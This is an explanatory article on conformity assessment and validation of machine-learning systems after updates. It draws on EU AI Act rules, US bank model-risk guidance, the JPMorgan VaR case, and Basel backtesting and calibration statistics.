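# Conformity assessment of high-risk machine-learning systems and the reuse of validation evidence after updates

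## What is being assessed, by whom, and what an update changes

Conformity assessment demonstrates whether a product, service or system fulfils specified requirements. Manufacturers and inspectors have long carried it out on lifts, toys and medical instruments. Lawmakers now also require it for machine-learning systems that can do serious harm, for instance by wrongly denying someone a loan or giving an urgent brain scan low priority. Developers retrain, adjust or replace these systems, in some cases several times a year, so a test report on one version may not apply to the next. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer than most organisations through model-risk management, in which they identify, validate, monitor and document models whose errors could cost them money. It is unclear how far this practice can replace assessment by an outside body, and how much of the evidence on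 one version can count for its successor.

### Learned models and written programs

A programmer who writes a loan-approval program by hand puts the rules into it: refuse anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year, say. A reviewer can then hold the code against a written specification and check line by line whether the program does what the bank wanted. The developer of a learned model chooses only a general form, and a fitting procedure finds the numbers. For a simple credit score the form may be

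p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where p is the estimated probability that an applicant defaults, the x's are facts about the applicant such as income and missed payments, and the b's are parameters. The procedure picks the b's that make the defaults and repayments in the bank's past loans as probable as possible. Nobody decides that the parameter for missed payments should be 0.8, and no specification exists under which 0.8 is right and 0.7 is wrong. Still, a reviewer can at least read this model. The neural network inside an image-analysis device may have millions of parameters, and none of them states what a haemorrhage looks like.

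Evaluators of security products have had the same problem. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products, a claim can be a list, such as the supported encryption methods and key sizes, and the tester checks each entry. According to *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways such evaluations fail, this method does not work for a machine-learning component because its behaviour is "a learned function, not a list". The component's version also changes whenever its parameters change, and testers have to discover its typical failures because no document specifies them.

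Safety engineers have a similar difficulty with the V-model, in which they break a system's requirements into narrower ones and then check each assembled part at its own level. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites the safety researcher Koopman for the view that machine learning breaks the V-model, because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. That may be slightly too strong, since one can write a requirement for a learned model, such as "find at least 95% of haemorrhages". But that requirement sets a rate, and engineers can check it only by testing the model on a sample of cases.

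If an assessor can learn so little from the code, they need other evidence. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, proposed collecting evidence separately on the training data, the training process and the finished model. They tried this on a malware detector that was supposed to withstand disguised attacks. The training data passed because it showed no sign of tampering, but the training process failed because it lacked two standard hardening techniques. The finished model caught none of the disguised malware, though it was required to catch more than 95%. Testing the finished model would have been enough to reject the detector, but the evidence on the training process helped explain the failure, which is useful for judging whether the next version will fail in the same way.

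### Two meanings of validation, and three kinds of assessor

Developers usually divide their labelled cases into three portions. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, then use a second portion to compare settings that the fitting procedure does not choose, such as how complex the model may become. They keep the test data out of both steps and use them only to judge the finished model. The separation matters because when a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one that scores best on the second portion, that score will overstate how well the model performs on new cases.

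Machine-learning developers usually call that second portion "validation data", as does the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune it, and "testing data" as data used for an independent evaluation before the system reaches the market. Banks use "validation" more broadly, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, defines it as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected for its use and where its limits lie, covering the model's design and assumptions as well as its scores. A European assessor who is sent "validation results" may therefore receive much more than expected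 from a bank or much less from a developer, so "tuning data" is the safer name for the developer's second portion.

Assessments also differ in who performs them. The standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts them by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

- First-party assessment is the work of whoever provides the thing. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first party.
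- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a hospital that tries a device on its own scans before buying.
- Third-party assessment requires an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

The vocabulary counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would be one. A bank's validation team is a first party, even if its offices are far from the developers'. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and user. The applicant, who is harmed by a wrong refusal, takes no part in the assessment. The most important outside assessors in EU law are notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out legally required conformity assessments.

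### A credit score and a scan-flagging device

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. In the second, the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Providers can avoid the Annex III classification by showing that their system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

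A bank might score consumer-loan applicants with a model that predicts default within twelve months, and retrain the model every quarter. Its score profiles people, and the model's use is listed in Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The bank may assess such a system itself, through what the Act calls internal control. In the United States, the same model comes under the nonbinding April 2026 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

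Although some defaults show up early, the bank never has a version's full twelve-month record while that version is in use, because it replaces the version every quarter. If a version goes into use on 1 January, the bank replaces it on 1 April, nine months before the earliest loans it scored complete their twelve months. By the time they do, the bank is installing its fifth version.

The other system reads scans as they arrive at a hospital and alerts a specialist when one looks urgent, such as a head CT with signs of bleeding. The FDA's *Product Classification* database calls this type of device "radiological computer-assisted triage and notification software" and places it in class II, the middle of the agency's three risk classes. Its maker must file a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. One example is Viz.ai's ContaCT,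 which the FDA put in class II in February 2018, according to RAPS's *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class II*.

In the regulatory description that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the device does not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and the usual order of work continues alongside it. A missed haemorrhage therefore waits no longer than it would have without the device, provided staff do not come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Even for this limited role, the US rule, as given in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires substantial evidence, including diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty, the effect on triage (such as time to review), and separate results by disease stage, imaging equipment and similar factors.

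In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs assessment by a notified body under medical-device law, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Neither system has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet. According to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended text, the requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

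### Five kinds of update

Engineers call the version now in use the incumbent and the proposed replacement the candidate. The developer's changes determine how much of the evidence on the incumbent is relevant to the candidate.

The smallest updates recalibrate the scores or move a threshold. If 7% of the applicants whom the model scored at 5% go on to default, the bank can correct the scores without changing the model. A common method sets ln(p′/(1−p′)) = a + b·ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the original score and p′ is the corrected probability, and fits only a and b. As long as b is positive, the applicants' ranking stays the same, so any earlier result about ranking holds exactly. Moving a threshold is even simpler. If the maker of the scan device lowers the score at which it sends an alert, the maker can recount misses and false alarms from the scores already on file. However, developers often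 recalibrate because the population has shifted, which is also a reason to distrust the old test data.

Retraining on fresh data of the same kind, as the bank does each quarter, changes every parameter, usually by a little, but does not change the code or the inputs. Even if overall accuracy hardly changes, individual decisions near the threshold can flip, and this may happen more in one group of applicants than in another. The Federal Reserve's guidance lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses when a model performs poorly, but it does not define the boundaries between them, so a bank has to decide which category a routine retraining falls into.

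A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new purpose starts from the fitted parameters and continues training on a smaller set of new cases. The maker of the head-scan device might do this to flag collapsed lungs on chest scans. The old test data contain no cases of the new kind, so the old results don't measure performance on the new task. They may no longer hold for the old task either, because both tasks now share the altered parameters. Under the AI Act, a change to the assessed intended purpose can also be a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment.

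A change of architecture alters the form of the model, though its purpose and even its training data may stay the same. For example, a bank might replace the formula above with an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. The labelled loans remain good test cases, but the new model's errors may differ from the old one's, and the bank's earlier reasoning about why the formula suited the problem doesn't apply to the ensemble.

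Finally, a supplier may replace a general-purpose model on which the system depends. Suppose the bank uses a language model from an outside provider to sort the entries on applicants' bank statements into categories, which then feed the credit score. The bank changes nothing, and one morning it has a different system. (The US guidance excludes generative AI from its scope, so it covers the score but not the component that prepares the inputs.)

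Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly this can happen. In September 2025, Facchini had language models from four providers decide whether to fund startups, and how generously, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, two of the four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the access route used in the original audit. The fourth was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini gave it exactly the same prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the nine effects under study, taken together, differed significantly from the year before. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern but not in any particular effect. A repeat five weeks later detected no further change.

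Every successor model also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts, so an auditor who relied on the old report would have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. DeepSeek's new model favoured these founders mainly by funding them more often, whereas its predecessor had given them more money. Customers also could not count on much warning. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and that the actual notice was shorter than stated in both cases that could be checked.

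### One result, one version

A test result describes the version that was tested. The software in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab, 2026) therefore stores each result as an evidence record and uses digital fingerprints to tie it to the exact model, data, code, policy and context behind it. If even one parameter changes, the model's fingerprint no longer matches. On a strict reading, each of the bank's quarterly retrainings would void every record that depends on the model. Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab regard rerunning every check after every change as defensible but burdensome, and point out that much of the work is unnecessary when the change affects only things that a given check never reads.

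Other papers also support reusing some evidence after an update. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, a result supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period in which it was obtained. A later change may require no action, human review or a retest, depending on the size of the change and what the result relies on. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that task definitions and scoring procedures can often be reused after an update, but that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially, even under a rapid release schedule.

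Suppose the scan device found 94 of the 100 haemorrhages in last year's test, and its maker has since retrained it. The scans and the radiologists' readings of them are as good as they were, but the result belongs to the old model, which the hospital is about to stop using. To claim a similar result for the retrained model, the maker needs further justification, perhaps a demonstration that the change cannot have affected those outputs or a new comparison of the two versions. The central questions are what justification is sufficient for applying one version's result to another, and who has the authority to accept it.

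## Independent validation and documentation in bank model-risk practice

In a US bank, the bank's own staff usually decide whether an earlier validation result still counts for an updated model. Their practice took shape under guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and on 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 still matters because, as the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out, banks built their validation cycles, documentation standards and organisational structures around it. It also contains detailed advice on matters that the new text leaves to each bank.

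### Effective challenge and materiality

Both texts rely on effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. In 2011 the agencies wrote that this requires incentives, competence and influence. In 2026 they listed nearly equivalent requirements: expertise, independence and organisational standing. Suppose the bank's latest retrained credit score would approve noticeably more applicants than the current one. A reviewer who doesn't understand the formula won't notice that the parameter for missed payments has shrunk. A reviewer who understands it but whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason not to object. An objection also has no effect if the head of consumer lending can install the new version anyway.

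The lending department works with the scores every day, but it may be a weak check on them. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance cautions that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and that they concentrate on whatever affects their own targets. If a score leads the bank to refuse good applicants, few people inside the bank may complain, because nobody there sees the loans that those applicants would have repaid.

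How closely reviewers examine a model depends on its materiality. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. If the bank uses the credit score to decide on $4 billion of consumer loans, the model's exposure is high, and its use in managing the bank's credit risk adds to its importance. The same formula in a $10 million pilot might count as immaterial. The bank could then simply list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Complexity, assumptions and data quality belong to a separate factor, inherent risk. Replacing the formula with several hundred decision trees therefore raises inherent risk even if the loan portfolio stays the same.

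The bank measures all of this by the consequences for itself. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation, but their 2026 definition refers only to adverse financial consequences. An applicant wrongly refused by the pilot model may lose as much as one wrongly refused by the main model, but that loss does not in itself make the pilot model material.

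### What validators examine in a credit score

The agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. To judge conceptual soundness, validators examine the developers' reasons for choosing the inputs, data and method, and run their own tests.

With a logistic formula, some of these tests are simple arithmetic. If the parameter for missed payments is 0.8, each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, so an applicant's probability of default rises from 5% to 10.5%. If the next retraining cuts the parameter to 0.1, it rises only to 5.5%. That could be correct, perhaps because a new input now carries most of the same information, but a validator should ask for the explanation before the new version goes into use. The 2011 guidance recommends this kind of sensitivity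 analysis, and also recommends changing several inputs at once because they may interact unexpectedly.

Validators also check whether the development data reasonably represent the bank's portfolio. For a credit score the match is never exact, because the bank knows how its borrowers behaved but not how the applicants it refused would have behaved, and each retraining uses borrowers whom earlier versions selected. A validator can't correct this gap from the bank's own loan files, but can require the bank to record it as a limitation and ask for outside evidence, such as how refused applicants fared with other lenders.

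An ensemble of trees has no single parameter for missed payments that a validator could inspect. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies now accept interpretability measures or comparison with other models. These methods can show which inputs drive the scores on the cases tested, but they are weaker grounds for predicting how the model will score unusual applicants.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. The 2011 guidance describes several procedures:

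- In process verification, staff confirm that the input data remain accurate, that the code is correct, and that only approved people can alter it.
- In benchmarking, they compare the score with an alternative such as a credit bureau's data. The agencies warned against taking too much comfort from a close match, and two models can indeed share the same error.
- They track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. If overrides consistently improve on the model's decisions, the model probably needs revision.

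Overrides are especially useful for a model the bank retrains every quarter, because loan officers can react to a strange score within days, while defaults take months to appear. The 2026 text keeps the general practice of checking performance as products, clients and markets change. But Orrick lists override analysis, code verification and specific benchmarking procedures among the details the agencies dropped.

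### The inventory, the file and the vendor

A validator needs good records of both the candidate and the incumbent to compare them. The 2011 guidance called for a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. An entry would describe the model's purpose, permitted uses, inputs and their sources, and outputs. It would also list the date of the last update, the people responsible, the dates of completed and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid.

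Banks are also instructed to list a variation of a model as a separate model, cross-referenced to the others, if it warrants its own validation. A bank that retrains a model four times a year therefore has to decide whether it has four models or one. If it keeps a single inventory entry, the validation date in that entry will soon refer to parameters that are no longer in use. Evidence records like those Mukhopadhyaya and Nallab propose would avoid this problem, but a bank's inventory does so only if the bank chooses to keep it in the same way.

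The 2011 standard for documentation was that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand how it operates, its limitations and its most important assumptions. The agencies suggested incentives for developers to write such documents, since people who know a model well may not see the point. A validation report was to state which aspects the validators had reviewed, what might go wrong under different economic conditions, and whether the bank needed to adjust the model or add other controls. In 2026 the agencies cut their section on documentation to two sentences, which mention continuity of operations, the tracking of recommendations and the repair of faulty models. A bank may well keep its old standard, but if it doesn't, the next validator may have the earlier scores without the reasoning needed to judge whether they still apply.

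Many banks buy a score, or parts of one, from a vendor who won't disclose the code. The 2011 guidance expected the vendor to supply development evidence, test results and a statement of limitations. The bank was to validate its own use of the product, monitor performance on its own borrowers and plan for the vendor ending support. Where it could not inspect the model, it was to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Under the 2026 guidance, the same principles apply, internal or outside parties may validate the model, and the bank should document and evaluate any customisation. Neither text sets a notice period for vendor updates, so a bank that wants to test a new version before it goes live must secure that right in the contract.

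### The two texts side by side

| | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in the verdict; reporting lines and pay can support this | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective; quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
| Timing | Validation before first use, as far as feasible; a review of each model at least once a year; full validation at fixed intervals as good practice | Validation usually before first use, though urgent business need may justify earlier use with added controls; no fixed interval |
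| Changes to a model | Validation before a material change or redevelopment goes live; independent review of adjustments and recalibrations | The frequency and scope of changes help to determine when and how the bank validates |
| Documentation | Enough detail for a reader unfamiliar with the model; itemised contents for the inventory | "Adequate" documentation; an inventory with enough information to understand the risks |

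Orrick describes the new guidance's treatment of independence as a notable shift. It is, though the 2011 text was less rigid than its reputation. The agencies wrote then that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. They let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The new text still lists sufficient independence as a condition of effective challenge and mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. But it omits most of the 2011 provisions supporting independence, including those that tied validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, gave them explicit authority to challenge developers, and gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. A junior validator could cite those provisions when raising an unwelcome finding.

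The older text was also more flexible on timing than many people assumed. In the yearly review, banks checked whether the existing validation was still sufficient, and the agencies wrote that this review could "simply affirm previous validation work". Banks could therefore already reuse evidence if someone looked at the model and decided that the evidence still held.

For the quarterly credit score, the two texts differ most in how they treat changes to a model. Under the 2011 guidance, a retraining that counted as redevelopment needed validation before it went live, while one that counted as recalibration needed independent review. The agencies also recommended testing the forecasts of the original and adjusted models against actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The 2026 text contains no such rule. It says that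 validation generally comes before a model's "first use", which a bank could apply to every retrained version or only to the original.

A sensible bank would state in its own policy how much validation a model update needs. The policy might allow a short review when the inputs and the form of the model stay the same, and require full validation if the approval rate moves by more than two percentage points or any important parameter changes sign. Thresholds like these are a matter of judgement, which the new guidance leaves to the bank.

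### Why the agencies rewrote the guidance, and what critics replied

The agencies state that the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model-risk management. The $30 billion threshold replaces an earlier one of $1 billion, though a bank below the new threshold may still need the guidance if its models are unusually complex or numerous.

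In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's cover letter, the agencies say they made the change because supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling called for an approach matched to each bank's risks. The law firm Davis Polk adds that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and quotes the OCC's aim of reducing "unnecessary burden". The industry had lobbied for such a change. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government for a risk-based approach that weighed prudent controls against the value of bringing AI into financial services.

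The complaint about examiners has some support. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some people had made the annual review more demanding than the guidance required. But over-reading by examiners does not justify removing the detail, and the agencies could have kept the longer text as a non-binding reference. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, so examiners now have only the general text to apply to the bank's score.

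Much of the published criticism concerns the agencies' exclusion of generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical but held that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, was less worried, arguing that examiners already have tools they can use. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general want Congress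 to move in the opposite direction from the agencies' exclusion.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator argued that these limits could obstruct oversight just as AI increases the risks.

The agencies promised in April to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC alone issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general.) The OCC (2026) notes that the April guidance continues to govern non-generative, non-agentic models, and that the framework is mainly for generative or agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory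 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it treats some model-risk principles as instructive for these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a system changes and how far it relies on models that an outside supplier continuously updates. The language model that sorts bank-statement entries for the credit score is one of these supplier-updated models. Like the April guidance, the framework sets no requirements for banks.

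Regulators elsewhere have kept closer to the 2011 approach. MathWorks, a maker of modelling software, lists Britain's SS3/18 and the 2017 version of Canada's E-23 among the local counterparts of SR 11-7. Both countries have since gone further. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority replaced SS3/18 with SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and makes independent validation one of its five principles. Canada's banking supervisor published a new E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and expressly covers AI and machine learning. A bank that lends in all three countries may therefore keep a separate validation team even if the US text allows otherwise.

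### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase changed the model that its chief investment office used to calculate its portfolio's value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in twenty. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the later investigation, the new model halved the calculated risk overnight. The portfolio was no safer than before, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on it that year. The bank had reversed the change by the time of its quarterly report in May, according to a letter from its finance chief to the securities regulator, quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*.

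A spreadsheet error was partly at fault. *Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) says the bank's own report blamed a formula error that lowered the VaR. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, describes the error as dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the volatility used in the model. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, for example, the change divided by the average is 10/105, or about 9.5%. Divided by the sum, it is 10/210, or about 4.8%. The error may not account for the whole fall in VaR, because the bank had also changed the method.

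The bank's internal review group found that staff were running the model's calculation on spreadsheets, in a way that was "error prone". A risk committee approved the model anyway, and the bank never automated the calculation. The reviewers were able to find the weakness but lacked, or did not use, the influence to get it fixed before the model went live. The bank's task force also found that some risk managers did not think themselves independent enough to challenge the investment office. When another risk model produced an estimate of possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, a key risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

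Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, spoke of "sloppy implementation" in remarks reported in IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. He was one of the chief executive's closest colleagues, and critics told Fortune (2013) that such a person should not have led the inquiry. Republican and Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations ran their own investigation, published as *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and also found failures in the bank's risk management.

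Forensic Legibility puts more weight on who proposed the change. The investment office had risk limits, and it was allowed to initiate a new way of measuring that risk that made its positions look safer. This emphasis seems right even if the spreadsheet error was an honest mistake. If the error had doubled the VaR, the traders would probably have complained the same day and someone would have found it, but they had little reason to look for an error that reduced it. The credit score is open to the same problem whenever the lending department asks for a retraining and the new version approves more loans. A validator can guard against this by running both versions on the same applicants and holding back the new one until the developers have explained the difference.

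The 2011 guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan changed its model. It warned that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk and recommended strict checks on the code that implements a model, but this did not prevent the failure. The guidance was not binding, yet the bank entered into consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC over the affair in January 2013, as JPMorgan Chase told its investors. The 2026 text omits the warning about spreadsheets and the advice on checking code, and it excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A VaR calculation would still count as a model because it applies statistical theory, but the bank now decides whether to check the spreadsheet behind it.

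## Backtesting predictions against outcomes

A one-day value-at-risk estimate is a forecast about tomorrow's loss, so a bank can compare it with what happened a day later. Bankers call this backtesting. The US capital rule for banks' trading activity, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), defines it as comparing a bank's estimates with actual outcomes "during a sample period not used in model development". The Federal Reserve classes it as one form of outcomes analysis.

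A backtest covers a different period from an ordinary test on held-out data. If a developer shuffles all of a bank's loans from 2023 to 2025 and sets aside a fifth for testing, the test loans come from the same months as the training loans, with the same interest rates and job market. The result estimates how the model would do on more loans made under those conditions. A backtest uses loans made after the model was fitted, so its result also reflects whatever has changed since. The strictest backtests use the predictions the bank recorded at the time, which nobody can adjust afterwards.

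Staff can monitor for drift without knowing outcomes, by comparing the latest inputs or scores with earlier ones. If applicants' average income falls by a tenth, they can see it within days. But the model's predictions may still be accurate for poorer applicants. They may also become less accurate while the inputs look normal, for instance if rising interest rates make the same sort of borrower default more often. In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) describe a commercial product for predicting sepsis whose alerts per patient rose substantially in a sample of 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. At least one large academic hospital had to switch the model off. Staff could count the alerts at once, but to learn how many were wrong they had to find out which patients had sepsis. Hellmeier and colleagues therefore treat drift as a trigger for a new validation,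 alongside a fixed schedule and events such as a safety incident.

### The Basel traffic-light test

The best-known backtest comes from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. A bank calculates its value at risk (VaR), an amount that the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. Each day the loss exceeds the VaR counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. *Internal models approach* places a bank with 0 to 4 exceptions in a green zone, 5 to 9 in an amber zone, and 10 or more in a red zone. The number of exceptions affects a multiplier that helps set the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

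If each day has the same probability p of an exception, and the days are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k exceptions:

P(k) = C(250, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(250−k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, and the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model falls outside the green zone in 10.8% of years. For a model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what it should be, the corresponding probabilities are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so it stays in the green zone in about 43.9% of years.

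The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates these probabilities for several exception rates. Grouped by zone, they are:

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the boundary reduces one type of error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would reject a correct model 1.4% of the time but accept a model with a 3% exception rate 37.5% of the time. The Committee therefore decided against a single threshold. In the amber zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act.

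The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) points out that the difference between a 1% and a 3% exception rate is large in money terms. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a VaR exceeded 1% of the time is nearly 25% higher than one exceeded 3% of the time. The test is much better at finding gross errors. If a spreadsheet mistake halved a 99% VaR, losses under the same distribution would exceed the halved figure on about 12% of days, and the bank could expect its tenth exception after roughly four months.

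The binomial formula assumes that an exception today does not make one tomorrow more likely. A model that adapts slowly to a turbulent market breaks this assumption because its exceptions cluster, so the count varies more from year to year than the table suggests. The count also discards information, since it treats a loss just inside the VaR the same as a large profit. US banks must therefore also record, for parts of their portfolio, the probability the model gave each day to a result at least as bad as the actual one. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a validator can use all 250 days to test it.

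The Basel Committee lists the 1996 paper that introduced the basic test as superseded, but it kept the test's three zones in its revised market-risk standards, known as the FRTB. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have implemented the standards, the EU applies them from 1 January 2027, and Britain expects to apply the part on internal models from 2028. US agencies proposed a new version in March 2026 without a start date. The existing US rule was still in force in August 2026, with the same boundaries at five and ten exceptions and multipliers from 3.00 to 4.00.

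The Commission also plans to suspend for three years the capital consequences of a companion test, which compares the profits calculated by a bank's risk model with those from its pricing systems. Trading desks had failed this test even when their models were not necessarily at fault. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the suspension depends on the European Parliament and the Council not objecting. Participants in an October workshop discussed further changes to the test, Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*.

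### Discrimination, calibration and rare defaults

US banks have no comparable rule for backtesting consumer credit scores. Their validators have to choose their own measures, and they need at least two, because a score can rank applicants well and still get the level of risk wrong.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. Validators often measure it by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual default rates, so about 5% of the borrowers scored at 5% should default. If a software fault doubled every score, the AUC would stay the same but the scores would be badly calibrated. A bank that only picks the safest 7,000 applicants might not notice, but one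 that sets interest rates from the scores would overcharge everybody.

To check calibration, a validator might take 1,000 loans that the model gave a 5% probability of default. The expected number of defaults is 50, and if defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. A total of 70 defaults would be almost three standard deviations too high, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. But defaults are not independent, because borrowers share an economy. If a recession raises everyone's risk to 6%, a total of 70 is unremarkable. The validator then has to decide whether the model's predictions should have accounted for the recession, which depends on what the bank uses the score for.

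A high score on either measure can also mislead. Hellmeier and colleagues report that the sepsis product seems to have used orders for antimicrobial drugs as an input. Doctors place these orders when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses them can match the outcomes well by reproducing the doctors' suspicions.

How much a backtest can establish depends mainly on the number of defaults, which may be small even in a large portfolio. If 2% of borrowers default, 20,000 loans contain about 400 defaults, enough to estimate the overall default rate fairly precisely. At the same rate, a subgroup of 300 loans to borrowers under 25 contains about six defaults, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The model could predict half the true default rate for young borrowers without the bank being able to detect the error.

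Sometimes a slice contains no failures at all, and a simple calculation shows how little this proves. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 600 borrowers in a bank's safest grade defaults, their true default rate could still be as high as 0.5%. A VaR model that goes a year without an exception has an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, which is above the 1% exception rate it is supposed to achieve.

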